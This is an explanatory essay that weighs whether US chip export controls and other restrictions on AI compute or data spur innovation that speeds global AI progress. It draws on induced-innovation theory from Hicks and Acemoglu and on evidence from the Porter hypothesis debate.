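# Do restrictions on AI spur innovation that speeds global progress?

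## What does it mean to say that restrictions could speed AI up?

Restrictions on AI are rules that limit the chips, computing power or data available to developers. The best-known example is the US rules that keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, largely to slow China's progress in AI. Some analysts and executives argue that such rules can have the opposite effect, because a developer who runs short of an input learns to need less of it or builds a substitute, and others then adopt what that developer found. The boldest form of the argument is that the whole world gets more capable AI sooner than it would have without restrictions.

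The worry predates AI chips. A 1996 National Academies report on cryptography warned that export controls could "stimulate the growth of significant foreign competition" (quoted in Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*).

### Compute and what developers get out of it

Compute is the processing power used to develop, train and run AI models. During training, computers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers using a large body of data. Running the finished model also takes compute, and takes more when the model works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Most of this happens on accelerators, chips built for AI calculation, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Huawei's Ascend line. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts the number of GPUs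 used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000 and cites estimates that training a model could take millions by 2030.

A developer can also get more from the chips it already has. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method gets from a given amount of compute, and it was rising fast long before anyone restricted chips. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months over twelve years, which is about a 262,000-fold reduction. Over the same period, hardware performance per dollar doubled every two years. Together, these trends cut the cost of a fixed capability by about three quarters each year. Anyone who credits an efficiency gain to a restriction has to show that the gain exceeded this background rate.

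Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a lab loses half its accelerators but finds a method that doubles its efficiency, its effective compute stays the same, while a second lab that copies the method and keeps all its accelerators doubles its effective compute.

### US chip controls since 2019

Export controls are government rules that forbid selling certain goods or services abroad, or require a licence to do so. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them in the United States. The current series of chip rules began on 16 May 2019, when BIS put Huawei and sixty-eight of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies need a licence to sell controlled goods to.

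According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, BIS extended the controls to China as a whole on 7 October 2022, covering high-end chips and the equipment and know-how for making them. Nvidia responded with the H800, which complied with the new limits but, according to Lin and Heim, matched the performance of the restricted H100. BIS closed that loophole on 17 October 2023. Nvidia's remaining product for China was the H20, whose computational performance RAND puts at 6.7 times worse than the H100's.

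After the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a strong and apparently cheap model in January 2025, the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 as well, and Nvidia took a charge of over $5 billion. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences, a reversal that John Villasenor describes in Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025). On 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy further. It replaced the presumption that licences for certain stronger chips, including Nvidia's H200, would be refused with case-by-case review. One condition limits a product's shipments to China and Macau to half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States.

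The US government tightened its chip export controls again in November 2026. The new rule took effect on 19 November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Sellers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use them to provide more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. They also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sent there might end up in China, though many US-owned buyers are exempt. The rule also limits how foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, can show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

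This history makes it hard to speak of a single restriction with a single effect. A Chinese lab training on H800s in 2023 faced far looser limits than one restricted to H20s a year later, and either could try to rent US chips in a data centre abroad.

Other restrictions limit training. A compute cap, for instance, would set a legal maximum on the operations used in training or on the hardware an actor may hold. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) connects the idea to chip controls. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls expect that AI may soon build its own successors without human help. Rhodium's analysts reason that if this is dangerous enough to justify "speed limits on frontier development", the United States can accept such limits only if China slows down too. Data law is another kind of restriction. Privacy rules limit the use of personal information and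 copyright limits the copying of books, articles and images, so a developer may have to train on less data, pay for licences or generate its own.

The effect of a restriction depends a good deal on whom it binds. US chip controls bind companies that are mostly behind, and leave the leading American labs free to buy as many chips as they can afford. A cap on training would bind the leaders, so any discovery it prompted would first have to make up for the progress lost at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI in the world at the time.

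### A chain of five claims

To get from a restriction to faster progress for the world, all of the following have to hold:

1. The restriction makes an input scarce for somebody.
2. The scarcity raises innovative effort, usually effort to use less of the input or to replace it.
3. The effort yields methods or chips that would not have come as soon without it.
4. Those methods or chips spread to other developers.
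5. The gain exceeds what the restriction cost.

Economists call the middle of this chain induced innovation, meaning innovation caused by an input becoming scarce or expensive. Any step in the chain can fail, including the first. In Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), Villasenor argues that a robust black market and rented computers abroad undermine the controls, but also that the controls have left Chinese engineers so short of compute that they have changed how they work. Both claims can be partly true, but the more chips engineers get despite the controls, the less innovation the shortage can explain.

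The hardest point to settle is probably whether a method would have come as soon without the restriction, because nobody can observe that counterfactual. DeepSeek might have found its methods even with plentiful chips. Lin and Heim add that American labs may have already made similar breakthroughs and kept them private, in which case DeepSeek made the methods public but barely advanced the frontier.

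Methods and chips also spread differently. DeepSeek released its models openly and described its training process in a technical paper, so a lab in California could read it the same week. Economists call it a spillover when others benefit from an innovation they did not pay for. A better Huawei chip, by contrast, adds to the compute that Huawei's customers can buy, but it does little for a lab that can already buy better chips from Nvidia.

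The losses from a restriction include experiments that the restricted labs never ran, models they trained late or not at all, and lost sales revenue that American chip companies might have spent on research. Evidence that a restriction produced some innovation is therefore far from enough to show that the gains outweighed the losses. The same problem arises in the older dispute over Michael Porter's claim that strict environmental rules can leave firms better off.

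### Trying harder, catching up, and moving the frontier

When people say that controls "backfire", they may mean that the restricted party tries harder, that it catches up with its rivals, or that the world's most advanced AI improves faster. One of these can happen without the others.

Suppose an American lab has 100 units of compute and a Chinese lab would have bought 50, but controls leave it with 20. The Chinese lab then doubles its algorithmic efficiency, which raises its effective compute to 40. Even with this innovation, it is worse off than it would have been with 50. Now the American lab copies the method, and its effective compute goes from 100 to 200. The frontier has moved forward, but the Chinese lab has a fifth of its rival's effective compute instead of half. Lin and Heim reassure American readers that companies with hundreds of thousands of the best chips can use the same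 discoveries to train still more powerful models. This is much less reassuring to anyone who hoped that controls would slow AI as a whole.

A country can also catch up without advancing the frontier. Chinese firms may build their own version of something that Nvidia or the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC already sells, which closes a gap but gives the world no new capability. The gap may also shrink because the leader has lost a large market and slowed down, in which case new advances come later.

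Much of the evidence in this debate concerns only effort. Liu and colleagues, for example, measured research spending, patents and inventors at Chinese firms after a 2007 US rule. All three increased. These increases are relevant to whether scarcity raises effort, but they don't show how far the results reached.

### Those who say controls speed China up

The technology analyst Dan Wang gave one of the clearest early statements of this argument in the Foreign Affairs essay *China's Sputnik Moment* (2021). Wang argues that Chinese industrial policy had mostly failed in semiconductors. The state wanted self-sufficiency, but the best private companies bought American parts because they were the best available. By removing that choice, sanctions aligned the companies' interests with the state's. Wang compares Huawei's new position to that of NASA in the 1960s, which funded the development of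 integrated circuits by paying almost any price for ones that worked. Small Chinese suppliers that previously could never have sold to Huawei began receiving its money and technical help.

Wang also made a checkable forecast that in a decade China would probably have advanced further under the controls than under a milder policy, in which Washington only screened Chinese investment and prosecuted theft of trade secrets. By January 2025, Wang had concluded that "on net, American restrictions have accelerated China's innovation drive", as Liu and colleagues quote from the Financial Times. On the weakest reading, "drive" means only that Chinese firms are trying harder.

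Villasenor argued, in a piece Brookings published that January, that "scarcity fosters innovation" by pushing engineers to use compute efficiently. American engineers have abundant compute and so feel less of this pressure, whereas DeepSeek's could not "brute-force their way" to good results and put their energy into training methods. Villasenor wrote only that the controls "may actually be accelerating" China's progress, and made part of the argument conditional on DeepSeek's cost figures being accurate. By August the emphasis had moved to hardware. On this argument, a shortage of American chips enlarges the market for Huawei's, so Huawei invests more. Its many phones and other devices abroad then help it sell data-centre chips there too.

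Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, was blunter. He told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that "all in all, the export control was a failure" because it gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to move faster (Fortune, 2025). He argued that buyers who cannot get Nvidia's chips take the second best, and that a local supply chain grows up around them. Nvidia stood to gain most from looser rules, which is a reason to check his claim against other evidence but doesn't make it false.

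Some who share this view concede that restrictions have slowed China so far. In Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Daniel Castro accepts that controls have delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to use worse technology, but argues that they will produce a stronger competitor in the long run. On his account, whether the controls slow China down or speed it up depends on the period considered.

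These writers are worried about China's position relative to America's. None of them claims, at least in these statements, that restrictions make the world's AI frontier advance sooner. Using their evidence to argue that restrictions speed global progress would also require showing that the innovations spread and that they add more to progress than the restrictions take away.

### Those who deny it

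Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary under President Biden, addressed the question in April 2024, after Huawei had put an advanced Chinese-made chip in a phone. According to Quartz, she said "the export controls are working because that chip is not nearly as good" as American ones, and is years behind them. This doesn't fully answer Huang or Wang, because it compares China with the United States, while the dispute is about how China's progress under the controls compares with what it would have been without them. A chip can be years behind American ones and still have arrived earlier than it would have without the controls.

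Lin and Heim address the argument more directly and make three objections. One is that efficiency gains are a normal part of AI development. American companies also work within fixed compute budgets and keep producing smaller models that perform well, so DeepSeek's gains may be part of the same trend. This is a strong objection to crediting the controls with everything DeepSeek achieved, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that the shortage produced some gains beyond the trend.

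They also argue that scarcity deprives developers of the resources they need to innovate. Developers run many experiments before they settle on a method, and a lab with fewer chips can run fewer of them. If less compute produced better innovation, they argue, small startups would be ahead of the companies that have invested heavily in AI chips. The comparison is rough, since startups also lack money and staff. The point about experiments is much harder to dismiss, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named the embargo on high-end chips as the company's main constraint.

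The remaining objection is that the controls had hardly begun to affect DeepSeek. It bought a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the controls began and trained its V3 model on H800s, which the early rules let Nvidia sell to China until October 2023. If this is right, DeepSeek's success does not show that controls fail or that they led to its new methods, and people who argue that restrictions speed AI up lose their favourite example.

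By the end of 2026 the disagreement had narrowed to a quantity that analysts can try to project. Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. Under looser rules, it projects that the American lead will peak at seven times in 2027 and fall by 2030 to five times, or to three times if China scales up its own chip production. Under strict enforcement, the lead reaches twelve times in 2027, then by 2030 either rises to seventeen times if Chinese production stays weak or falls to five times if it grows strongly. Strict controls with strong Chinese production therefore produce the same fivefold lead in 2030 as loose controls with weak production. If strict controls cause the strong production, as Huang and Villasenor believe, most of their apparent advantage is gone by 2030. But if Chinese production would grow at much the same pace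 either way, because Beijing wants self-reliance whatever Washington does, strict controls leave China with considerably less compute.

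## When does scarcity lead to more innovation, according to economic theory?

Economists have linked scarcity to invention since at least 1932, when John Hicks wrote in *The Theory of Wages* that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind". Hicks meant inventions that use less of whatever has become more expensive. He argued that so many inventions saved labour because capital in Europe had long grown faster than the workforce, which made labour relatively expensive.

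Hicks called inventions prompted by a price change induced, and all others autonomous. He noted that some induced inventions are worth adopting only at the new prices. An AI example would be a method that saves chips but takes weeks of extra engineering for every model, which makes no sense for a lab that can buy more chips. Others would have been worth adopting at the old prices too, had they been known, such as a method that trains the same model on fewer chips at no other cost. Only this second kind benefits a lab that never faced the shortage. Hicks thought such inventions were "perhaps not very common", and expected them to matter most in industries that had stuck to old methods for a long time, which is hardly true of AI.

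The best-known historical case comes from H. J. Habakkuk's *American and British Technology in the Nineteenth Century* (1962). Land in the United States was cheap, so farming paid well, and factories had to offer high wages to attract workers. Habakkuk argued that American manufacturers therefore had more reason than British ones to replace workers with machines, and that American technology progressed faster as a result.

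Historians have disputed this ever since. James and Skinner (1984), in *The Resolution of the Labor Scarcity Paradox*, separate the claim that Americans used more machines from the claim that they invented better ones. Peter Temin had questioned even the first claim in 1966, pointing out that interest rates were higher in America than in Britain, which made capital more expensive and gave American manufacturers little reason to use more of it. James and Skinner answer that American firms were more mechanised in only a few industries, such as guns, clocks and farm implements, where machines complemented cheap natural resources. These industries made up 7 percent of American manufacturing output in 1849. Habakkuk himself had conceded that the English were still ahead in most fields in the 1850s.

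The hypothesis that high wages led to faster innovation also depends on an assumption about technology. As *Factor Substitution and Labor Productivity Growth in American Manufacturing, 1839–1899* (1972) summarises it, "technical possibilities were richest at the capital intensive end of the spectrum". Without that assumption, high wages explain why inventors worked on machines, but not why they made faster progress than inventors elsewhere.

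### Acemoglu's condition

Daron Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, worked out when scarcity leads to more technical advance and when it leads to less. In the main version of his model, one firm develops a technology and sells it to many producers. Their output depends on labour L, on other inputs Z such as capital and land, and on the level of technology θ. Write this relationship as G(L, Z, θ). Better technology costs more to develop, and the developer's profit is greatest at the θ that maximises

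G(L, Z, θ) − cost(θ).

So the developer keeps improving the technology until one more step would add no more to G than it costs.

Now suppose there are fewer workers. The developer will advance the technology further if one more step is worth more with a smaller workforce, and will stop sooner if it is worth less. Which happens depends on the sign of the cross-derivative ∂²G/∂L∂θ, which measures how the value of improving the technology changes with the number of workers. Because the order of differentiation doesn't matter, it also measures how better technology changes the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more worker.

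This is why Acemoglu can state his result in terms of the marginal product. Technology is "strongly labor saving" if an advance lowers the marginal product of labour, and "strongly labor complementary" if an advance raises it. Scarce labour encourages advances in labour-saving technology and discourages advances in labour-complementary technology. In symbols, with subscripts for derivatives,

dθ/dL = G_Lθ / (cost″(θ) − G_θθ).

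The denominator is positive because Acemoglu assumes that each further step of development is harder and brings less benefit than the last. The sign therefore depends only on G_Lθ.

In one of Acemoglu's worked examples, a technology shifts tasks from workers to machines. The developer's best choice of technology level is θ = 1 − L^(1/3), where L is the size of the workforce. When a minimum wage raises pay from 4 to 5, employers cut the workforce from 1/64 to 1/125 (the units are arbitrary), and the technology level rises from 0.75 to 0.80. In examples of this kind, total output can rise even though fewer people work, but it can also fall because the economy loses what the other workers would have produced.

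The same definitions apply to compute. An advance is compute-saving if it lowers the value of an extra unit of compute, and compute-complementary if it raises that value. A method that trains a given model with half the compute saves compute in the everyday sense, but it is compute-complementary if it makes each chip so productive that the lab wants more chips than before. In that case, a chip shortage would weaken the lab's reason to look for the method.

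### Why scarcity discourages innovation in most growth models

In most economic growth models, scarce labour slows technological progress. Acemoglu traces this to two effects. With fewer workers to use a new technology, its inventor has a smaller market. Higher wages also cut the profits of the firms that would buy it. In the first models that treated innovation as a product of the economy itself, a smaller workforce permanently lowers the growth rate, while in later versions it lowers the level of technology.

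Standard production functions imply that labor scarcity discourages technological advance. The most common, the Cobb-Douglas function, multiplies powers of the inputs together. If technology raises output by the same percentage at any number of workers, it also raises what each extra worker adds. G_Lθ is then always positive, which is the condition for scarcity to discourage advance.

A closer parallel to AI is a technology that multiplies an input, as algorithmic efficiency multiplies compute. In Acemoglu's version, the level of technology, θ, multiplies labour, so better technology acts like a larger workforce. Such a technology can be labour-saving only if capital is a poor substitute for labour. In the extreme case, each machine needs a fixed amount of effective labour, and any more is useless. If workers then become twice as effective, the firm needs only half as many. But if the firm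 can easily use the additional effective labour, better technology makes each worker more valuable, and a shortage of workers makes the technology less worth developing. Whether scarce compute encourages work on algorithmic efficiency therefore depends on how quickly the benefits of more effective compute run out.

Scarcity is more likely to encourage innovation when the technology takes over tasks entirely from the scarce input. Acemoglu shows that technology tends to be labour-saving in models where machines replace workers. A similar case in AI might be replacing a long stretch of trial-and-error training with worked solutions bought from human experts.

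*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) names the two forces that determine which inputs innovation favours. The price effect draws innovators towards scarce inputs, because saving an expensive input is worth more. The market size effect draws them towards abundant inputs, because there are more units to improve. People who argue that chip controls spur efficiency usually mention only the price effect. But a method that makes every chip 10 percent more productive is also worth less to a lab with fewer chips, and it isn't obvious which effect is bigger.

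Most growth models assume that technology complements labour, but Acemoglu calls this an open empirical question whose answer probably varies by industry and period. The theory therefore doesn't show that scarcity discourages innovation in practice. When he extends the model to several industries, the same shortage can speed up technology in some and slow it in others. Similarly, a chip shortage could encourage some lines of AI research and hold back others, so one successful method from a restricted lab is little evidence of how the shortage affected the lab's research as a whole.

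### When an induced advance is a real gain

Even when scarcity leads to more advanced technology, the economy may gain nothing from it. Acemoglu shows this with a benchmark economy in which each firm chooses its own technology, pays the full cost and keeps the full benefit. Firms then choose the technology that maximises output minus the cost of the technology, given the inputs available.

Think of net output as a hill, with different technologies laid out from left to right. Firms are already at the top, where the ground is flat, so a small step in either direction barely changes their height. Mathematically, when the labour supply changes, net output Y changes by

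dY/dL = ∂Y/∂L + (∂Y/∂θ)(dθ/dL).

The last term, the effect of induced technology, is zero because ∂Y/∂θ is zero at the top of the hill (an application of the envelope theorem). A small loss of workers therefore reduces output by exactly what those workers would have added, and the new technology offsets none of the loss. Larger induced changes don't raise output at the original supply of labour either, since every other point on the hill is lower.

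Acemoglu applies this to Habakkuk's case. If scarce labour led American firms in such an economy to adopt machines that British firms did not use, those machines would have lowered net output in Britain, where labour was cheaper. Otherwise British firms would have adopted them too.

This is a problem for Villasenor's argument that American engineers neglect efficiency because they have so much compute. Compute is expensive even when a company can buy as much as it likes, so a lab in the benchmark economy would already do all the efficiency research worth its cost. A restriction can produce a real gain only if something was holding that research back.

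Acemoglu considers two such market failures. The first is knowledge spillovers. When a firm's advances also make other firms more productive, the firm ignores that benefit and stops improving its technology before net output reaches its maximum, so a push towards better technology raises net output. The second is market power, where the developer of a technology keeps only part of the gain its customers get. Porter's claim about environmental rules also requires some kind of market failure.

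AI research has spillovers. When a lab publishes an efficient training method, every competitor can use it for free, so labs probably do less of this work than would be best for the industry. This gives the case for restrictions a sound theoretical basis that it would otherwise lack. But spillovers only make an induced advance more valuable if it happens. Whether scarcity induces one still depends on the cross-derivative, and restrictions speed progress only if the advance is worth more than what the missing compute would have produced.

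### The direction of innovation and its rate

Hicks wrote about "invention of a particular kind", which is a claim about the direction of innovation, whereas faster global progress is a claim about its rate. People often infer the second from the first, partly because a change of direction is easy to see. If engineers who are short of chips publish many papers on saving memory, anyone can count those papers, but nobody can count the papers the same engineers would have written on other subjects.

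*The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion of Technical Change* (Thirtle and Ruttan, 1986) reviews economists' models of how scarcity affects innovation. In Ahmad's model from the 1960s, a business has a fixed amount of "innovating skill and time" and can use it to develop any one of a range of techniques. Some use a lot of labour and little capital, and others the reverse. When wages rise, the business puts the same effort into developing a different technique. How much the whole range of techniques improves over time depends on how much the business spends on research.

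In Charles Kennedy's version, which *Localized and Biased Technologies* (Acemoglu 2014) describes, faster progress in making one input productive means slower progress with the other. On this view, Chinese engineers who turn to efficiency because they lack chips give up whatever else they would have worked on. The world gains from the switch only if efficiency research yields more progress than the work it replaces, or spills over to others more. Habakkuk's hypothesis needed the same kind of assumption about machines.

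In Hans Binswanger's models from the 1970s, the firm chooses its research budget, so the models cover both the direction and the rate of innovation. As Thirtle and Ruttan summarise them, a firm puts more research into saving an input when it expects the total cost of that input to rise. Total cost is price times quantity, so a higher price may not lead to more of this research if the firm also uses much less of the input. The research budget grows when the firm's output becomes more valuable, because its price rises or the firm sells more of it.

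Binswanger's result on budgets suggests that chip controls affect chipmakers and AI labs differently. Chinese labs lose an input, while a Chinese chipmaker such as Huawei loses a competitor and can sell more chips at higher prices, which gives it a reason to spend more on research. This incentive comes from a bigger market rather than from scarcity, and it requires no special condition on the cross-derivative. The controls also shrink Nvidia's market, which weakens its reason to invest. Evidence that Huawei is spending more on chip design is therefore weak support for the idea that a lab short of chips will find better algorithms.

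The direction of innovation also affects how widely a discovery is useful. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1969 that technical progress is often local, as Acemoglu's 2014 paper explains. Firms get better at using their own mix of capital and labour, and similar mixes, but firms with a very different mix may learn nothing useful from them. Something similar could happen in AI if engineers on small clusters of weak chips solved problems that labs with huge clusters of strong chips don't have.

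### What happens to a lab that loses half its compute

A short calculation with made-up value functions illustrates how Acemoglu's condition might apply to an AI lab. The numbers are not estimates.

Let A be the lab's algorithmic efficiency and C its compute, so that its effective compute is E = A × C. Let V(E) be the value that the lab gets from effective compute, whether in revenue or in progress towards some other goal. A small gain in efficiency is worth

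∂V/∂A = C × V′(E).

This has a market size part, C, and a price part, V′(E), which is the value of one more unit of effective compute. When the lab loses chips, C falls. V′(E) usually rises, because each unit matters more when there are fewer. Differentiating again, this time with respect to compute, shows which part wins:

∂²V/∂A∂C = V′(E) + E × V″(E) = V′(E)(1 − η), where η = −E × V″(E)/V′(E).

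η measures how fast the benefits of effective compute diminish. If η is 2, a 1 percent increase in effective compute lowers the value of a further unit by about 2 percent. A compute shortage makes efficiency more valuable when η is above 1 (efficiency is then "compute-saving") and less valuable when η is below 1 ("compute-complementary"). If η is the same at every scale, halving compute multiplies the value of a small efficiency gain by 2^(η − 1).

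Suppose first that V = √E, so that η is one half. The lab always has good uses for more capability, and quadrupling its effective compute doubles V. If it loses half its chips, an additional unit of effective compute is worth 1.41 times as much, but an efficiency gain now applies to half as many chips, so the gain is worth only 0.71 times as much as before. The lab would therefore do less efficiency research and move some of its people to other work.

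With V = log E, η is exactly 1, and each doubling of effective compute adds the same value, however much the lab already has. When compute is halved, the two parts cancel, so efficiency is worth the same as before. The lab does the same efficiency research as it would have done without the restriction, so the restriction does not cause the discoveries that follow.

In the last case, V = −1/E and η is 2. Value rises towards a ceiling, so extra effective compute is worth much more to a company that has too little than to one that has plenty. A company that needs a model just good enough to run its customer service might be in this position. Halving its compute doubles the value of an efficiency gain, which gives it a strong reason to put more people on improving efficiency. Only in this case, of the three, does the restriction spur efficiency research.

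Binswanger's point about total cost leads to the same test. An extra unit of compute is worth A × V′(E), so the lab's whole stock, valued at that rate, is worth E × V′(E). Dividing this by A gives the value of an efficiency gain. So if A stays the same, scarcity makes efficiency more valuable only if the lab's smaller stock of compute, valued this way, is worth more in total than the larger stock was.

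It is hard to say which case is closest to a real lab, and η probably differs between labs and between uses. If a model's value rose in proportion to the fall in its prediction error, and that error fell in proportion to E^(−0.05), η would be 1.05. Halving compute would then raise the value of efficiency by less than 4 percent. But customers don't pay for low prediction error itself. A lab racing to match a rival's product may place a very high value on the last improvement it needs to catch up, and very little on the next one.

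If each further step in efficiency costs at least as much as the one before, even a lab with a high η would not get all its effective compute back. With half the chips, each step in efficiency yields half as many units of effective compute. If the lab returned to its old level, one more unit would be worth the same as before the restriction, so the last step would be worth half as much as before but cost at least as much. The lab would therefore stop earlier. If V = −1/E and each step costs the same, the lab raises its efficiency by 41 percent and ends up with 71 percent of its old effective compute. To get past its old level, it would need help it didn't pay for, such as government subsidies or methods shared by other labs in the same position, or an unexpectedly cheap discovery.

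The calculation also leaves out the compute that research uses. A shortage makes efficiency gains more valuable, but it can also make them harder to find by limiting that research.

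## Did environmental regulation produce the gains that Porter predicted?

Economists have spent more than thirty years testing whether a restriction can pay for itself, mostly by studying pollution rules. The debate began in 1991, when Michael Porter of Harvard Business School wrote in *Scientific American* that strict environmental regulation often gives companies an advantage over their rivals. According to *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013), nearly all economists at the time believed the opposite. A rule takes options away from a firm, and a firm that already makes the most profitable choice can't gain from having fewer options.

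### Pollution as waste

Porter and van der Linde (1995) gave the full argument in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*. They see pollution as a sign of waste, because what leaves a factory as smoke or wastewater is often material the company paid for. Managers overlook much of this waste. One chemical producer thought it had 40 waste streams until an audit found 497. Porter and van der Linde argue that a strict rule makes managers look for waste, and that the savings they find can exceed the cost of complying. The paper's term for these savings is "innovation offsets".

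In one of their cases, regulations forced Dow Chemical to close the ponds where it evaporated wastewater from cleaning hydrochloric gas with caustic soda. Dow redesigned the process to clean the gas partly with water first, so it needed less caustic soda and could reuse some of the waste as raw material elsewhere in the plant. The change cost $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year.

Porter and van der Linde don't expect every rule to work this way. They think a good rule sets a goal and leaves the method to the company, rewards continuous improvement, and creates as little uncertainty as possible. They prefer pollution taxes and tradable permits to rules that prescribe equipment, and suggest that regulators commit to a standard for about five years. US chip controls leave labs free to choose how they save compute. But the US government has tightened and loosened the controls so often that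 a Chinese lab can't know whether a costly effort to do without Nvidia's best chips will still be worthwhile when it is finished.

### Ten-dollar bills on the ground

Dow waited for a regulator before spending $250,000 on changes that saved it $2.4 million a year. Porter and van der Linde argue that companies miss many such savings, contrary to the common assumption in economics that firms will already have found them. In Green Lights, a US government programme that advised companies on efficient lighting, nearly 80 percent of the projects paid for themselves within two years, yet companies carried them out only after they joined. This is good evidence that firms miss savings, but Green Lights was voluntary and helped them through advice and persuasion, not a restriction.

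Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) replied in *Tightening Environmental Standards* that offsets are special cases and tiny compared with the cost of controlling pollution. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* summarises their evidence. The United States has hundreds of thousands of regulated firms, so it would be surprising if none had gained. Officials at Dow and three other companies that Porter and van der Linde had praised said that environmental protection was still a significant net cost. In 1992 Americans spent $102 billion on controlling pollution, and the estimated offsets came to less than $2 billion. Porter and van der Linde complain that cost studies miss some savings, and the official figures may well do so, but the true offsets would have to be more than fifty times the estimate to cover the cost.

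According to Ambec and colleagues, David Popp argues that returns to research are very uneven, so a few innovations repay the cost of a regulation many times over while the average one does not. He suggests that both sides could therefore be right about their own evidence. The same pattern could hold for AI labs under chip controls.

### Why firms might miss profitable savings

Ambec and colleagues review several explanations for the missed savings. One is managerial inertia. A manager who gives too much weight to the present keeps putting off a new process because its cost comes before its benefit, and a rule ends the delay. Another explanation is that managers may exaggerate the cost of new technology to the owners, who know less about it, and keep the difference for themselves. A rule can make this harder.

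Other explanations assume that firms do maximise profit but that markets fail, as in Acemoglu's theory. When knowledge spills over between firms, a rule that makes them all adopt a cleaner and more productive technology can leave the whole industry better off. When firms have market power, a strict rule can benefit one country because it may commit that country's firms to cutting costs, which helps them take customers from foreign rivals.

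Inertia is a less convincing explanation for missed opportunities in AI than in pollution control. Outside a few heavily polluting industries, pollution control made up only about 3 percent of American firms' capital spending in 1991, so managers plausibly paid little attention to it. Compute, by contrast, is among the largest expenses of any leading AI lab. Spillovers between labs are a better reason to expect missed opportunities. But Ambec and colleagues cite Joshua Gans, who showed that a tighter cap on emissions reduces the use of fossil fuels and therefore the reward for using them more efficiently. This is the market size effect in Acemoglu's theory, and it would apply equally to a cap on compute.

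### The weak, narrow and strong versions

People who argued about Porter's hypothesis often meant different things by it. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, separated three versions:

- **Weak:** regulation stimulates certain kinds of innovation.
- **Narrow:** certain types of regulation stimulate innovation, namely those that set outcomes and leave the process to the firm.
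- **Strong:** firms normally miss some profitable opportunities, and the shock of a new rule leads them to products or processes that both comply with it and raise profits.

The weak version of Porter's hypothesis can be true even if firms lose money. Jaffe and Palmer point out that if firms were already maximising profit, the extra innovation must cost them more than it brings in, leaving aside the value of cleaner air and water.

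Jaffe and Palmer compared research spending in US manufacturing industries with what each industry had spent on pollution control in earlier years, using data up to 1991. When an industry's compliance spending rose by 1 percent, its research spending rose by about 0.15 percent. They found no detectable effect on successful patent applications. They could not tell whether the additional research reflected new thinking or was "merely an expensive diversion" from other projects. They also noted that the supply of researchers is nearly fixed in the short run, so more research in one industry may mean less in another.

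Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues (2009) tested all three versions in *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance*, using a 2003 survey of about 4,200 manufacturing facilities in seven countries. Managers reported how strict their environmental rules were, whether they had a research budget for environmental matters, and how the business was doing. Facilities under very strict rules were more likely to have such a budget, as the weak version predicts. So were those that considered performance standards important. Rules prescribing a technology had no such effect, which fits the narrow version, but environmental taxes had no such effect either, which doesn't fit it.

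The strong version of Porter's hypothesis, that strict rules make firms more profitable overall, failed. Strict rules led to more environmental research, which raised the chance that a facility was profitable by an estimated 0.018. But the rules directly reduced that chance by 0.078, so the research made up for less than a quarter of the loss. The survey relies on managers' own judgement and covers only one moment, so it could have missed gains that took years to arrive. When Lanoie and colleagues looked at all research spending instead of environmental research alone, they no longer found that strict rules increased it, as one would expect if firms mostly moved researchers from other work.

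Later reviews cover much more evidence. In *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) combined 58 papers and found that regulation generally increases green innovation. Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, collected more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications on productivity and competitiveness. The most common result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more likely in studies of states, regions or countries than in studies of firms or industries, which Cohen and Tubb consider consistent with the strong version. But a country's average productivity can also rise without any firm inventing anything. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes how some firms close because they can't cope with a new rule, and production moves to more productive firms.

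Some recent work is more favourable to Porter. *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* (2024) reports support for both the weak and strong versions, with larger gains in innovation and exports in countries that pollute more. Mansouri and Tounsi (2026), in *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness*, studied 48 countries from 1995 to 2021 and found that environmental taxes raised productivity and research spending in developed economies but had little effect in developing ones. To isolate the effect of the taxes, they used countries' earlier carbon dioxide emissions. This method works only if earlier emissions affect productivity through taxes alone, which is hard to believe, since emissions also reflect how much heavy industry a country has.

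The weak version has held up well, and the narrow version has some support. The strong version may be true of some countries and over long periods, but it is not a safe assumption about any particular rule.

### From a firm's profit to the world's progress

Even if the strong version were true, it would not show that restrictions speed up AI. Suppose a rule costs a firm $10 million and leads it to an innovation that earns it $12 million. The firm is better off, as Porter predicted. But if $5 million of those earnings came at the expense of its rivals, the world has gained only $7 million from the innovation and is $3 million worse off, leaving aside the environment. Much of Porter's argument is about beating foreign competitors, which doesn't by itself advance the world's frontier.

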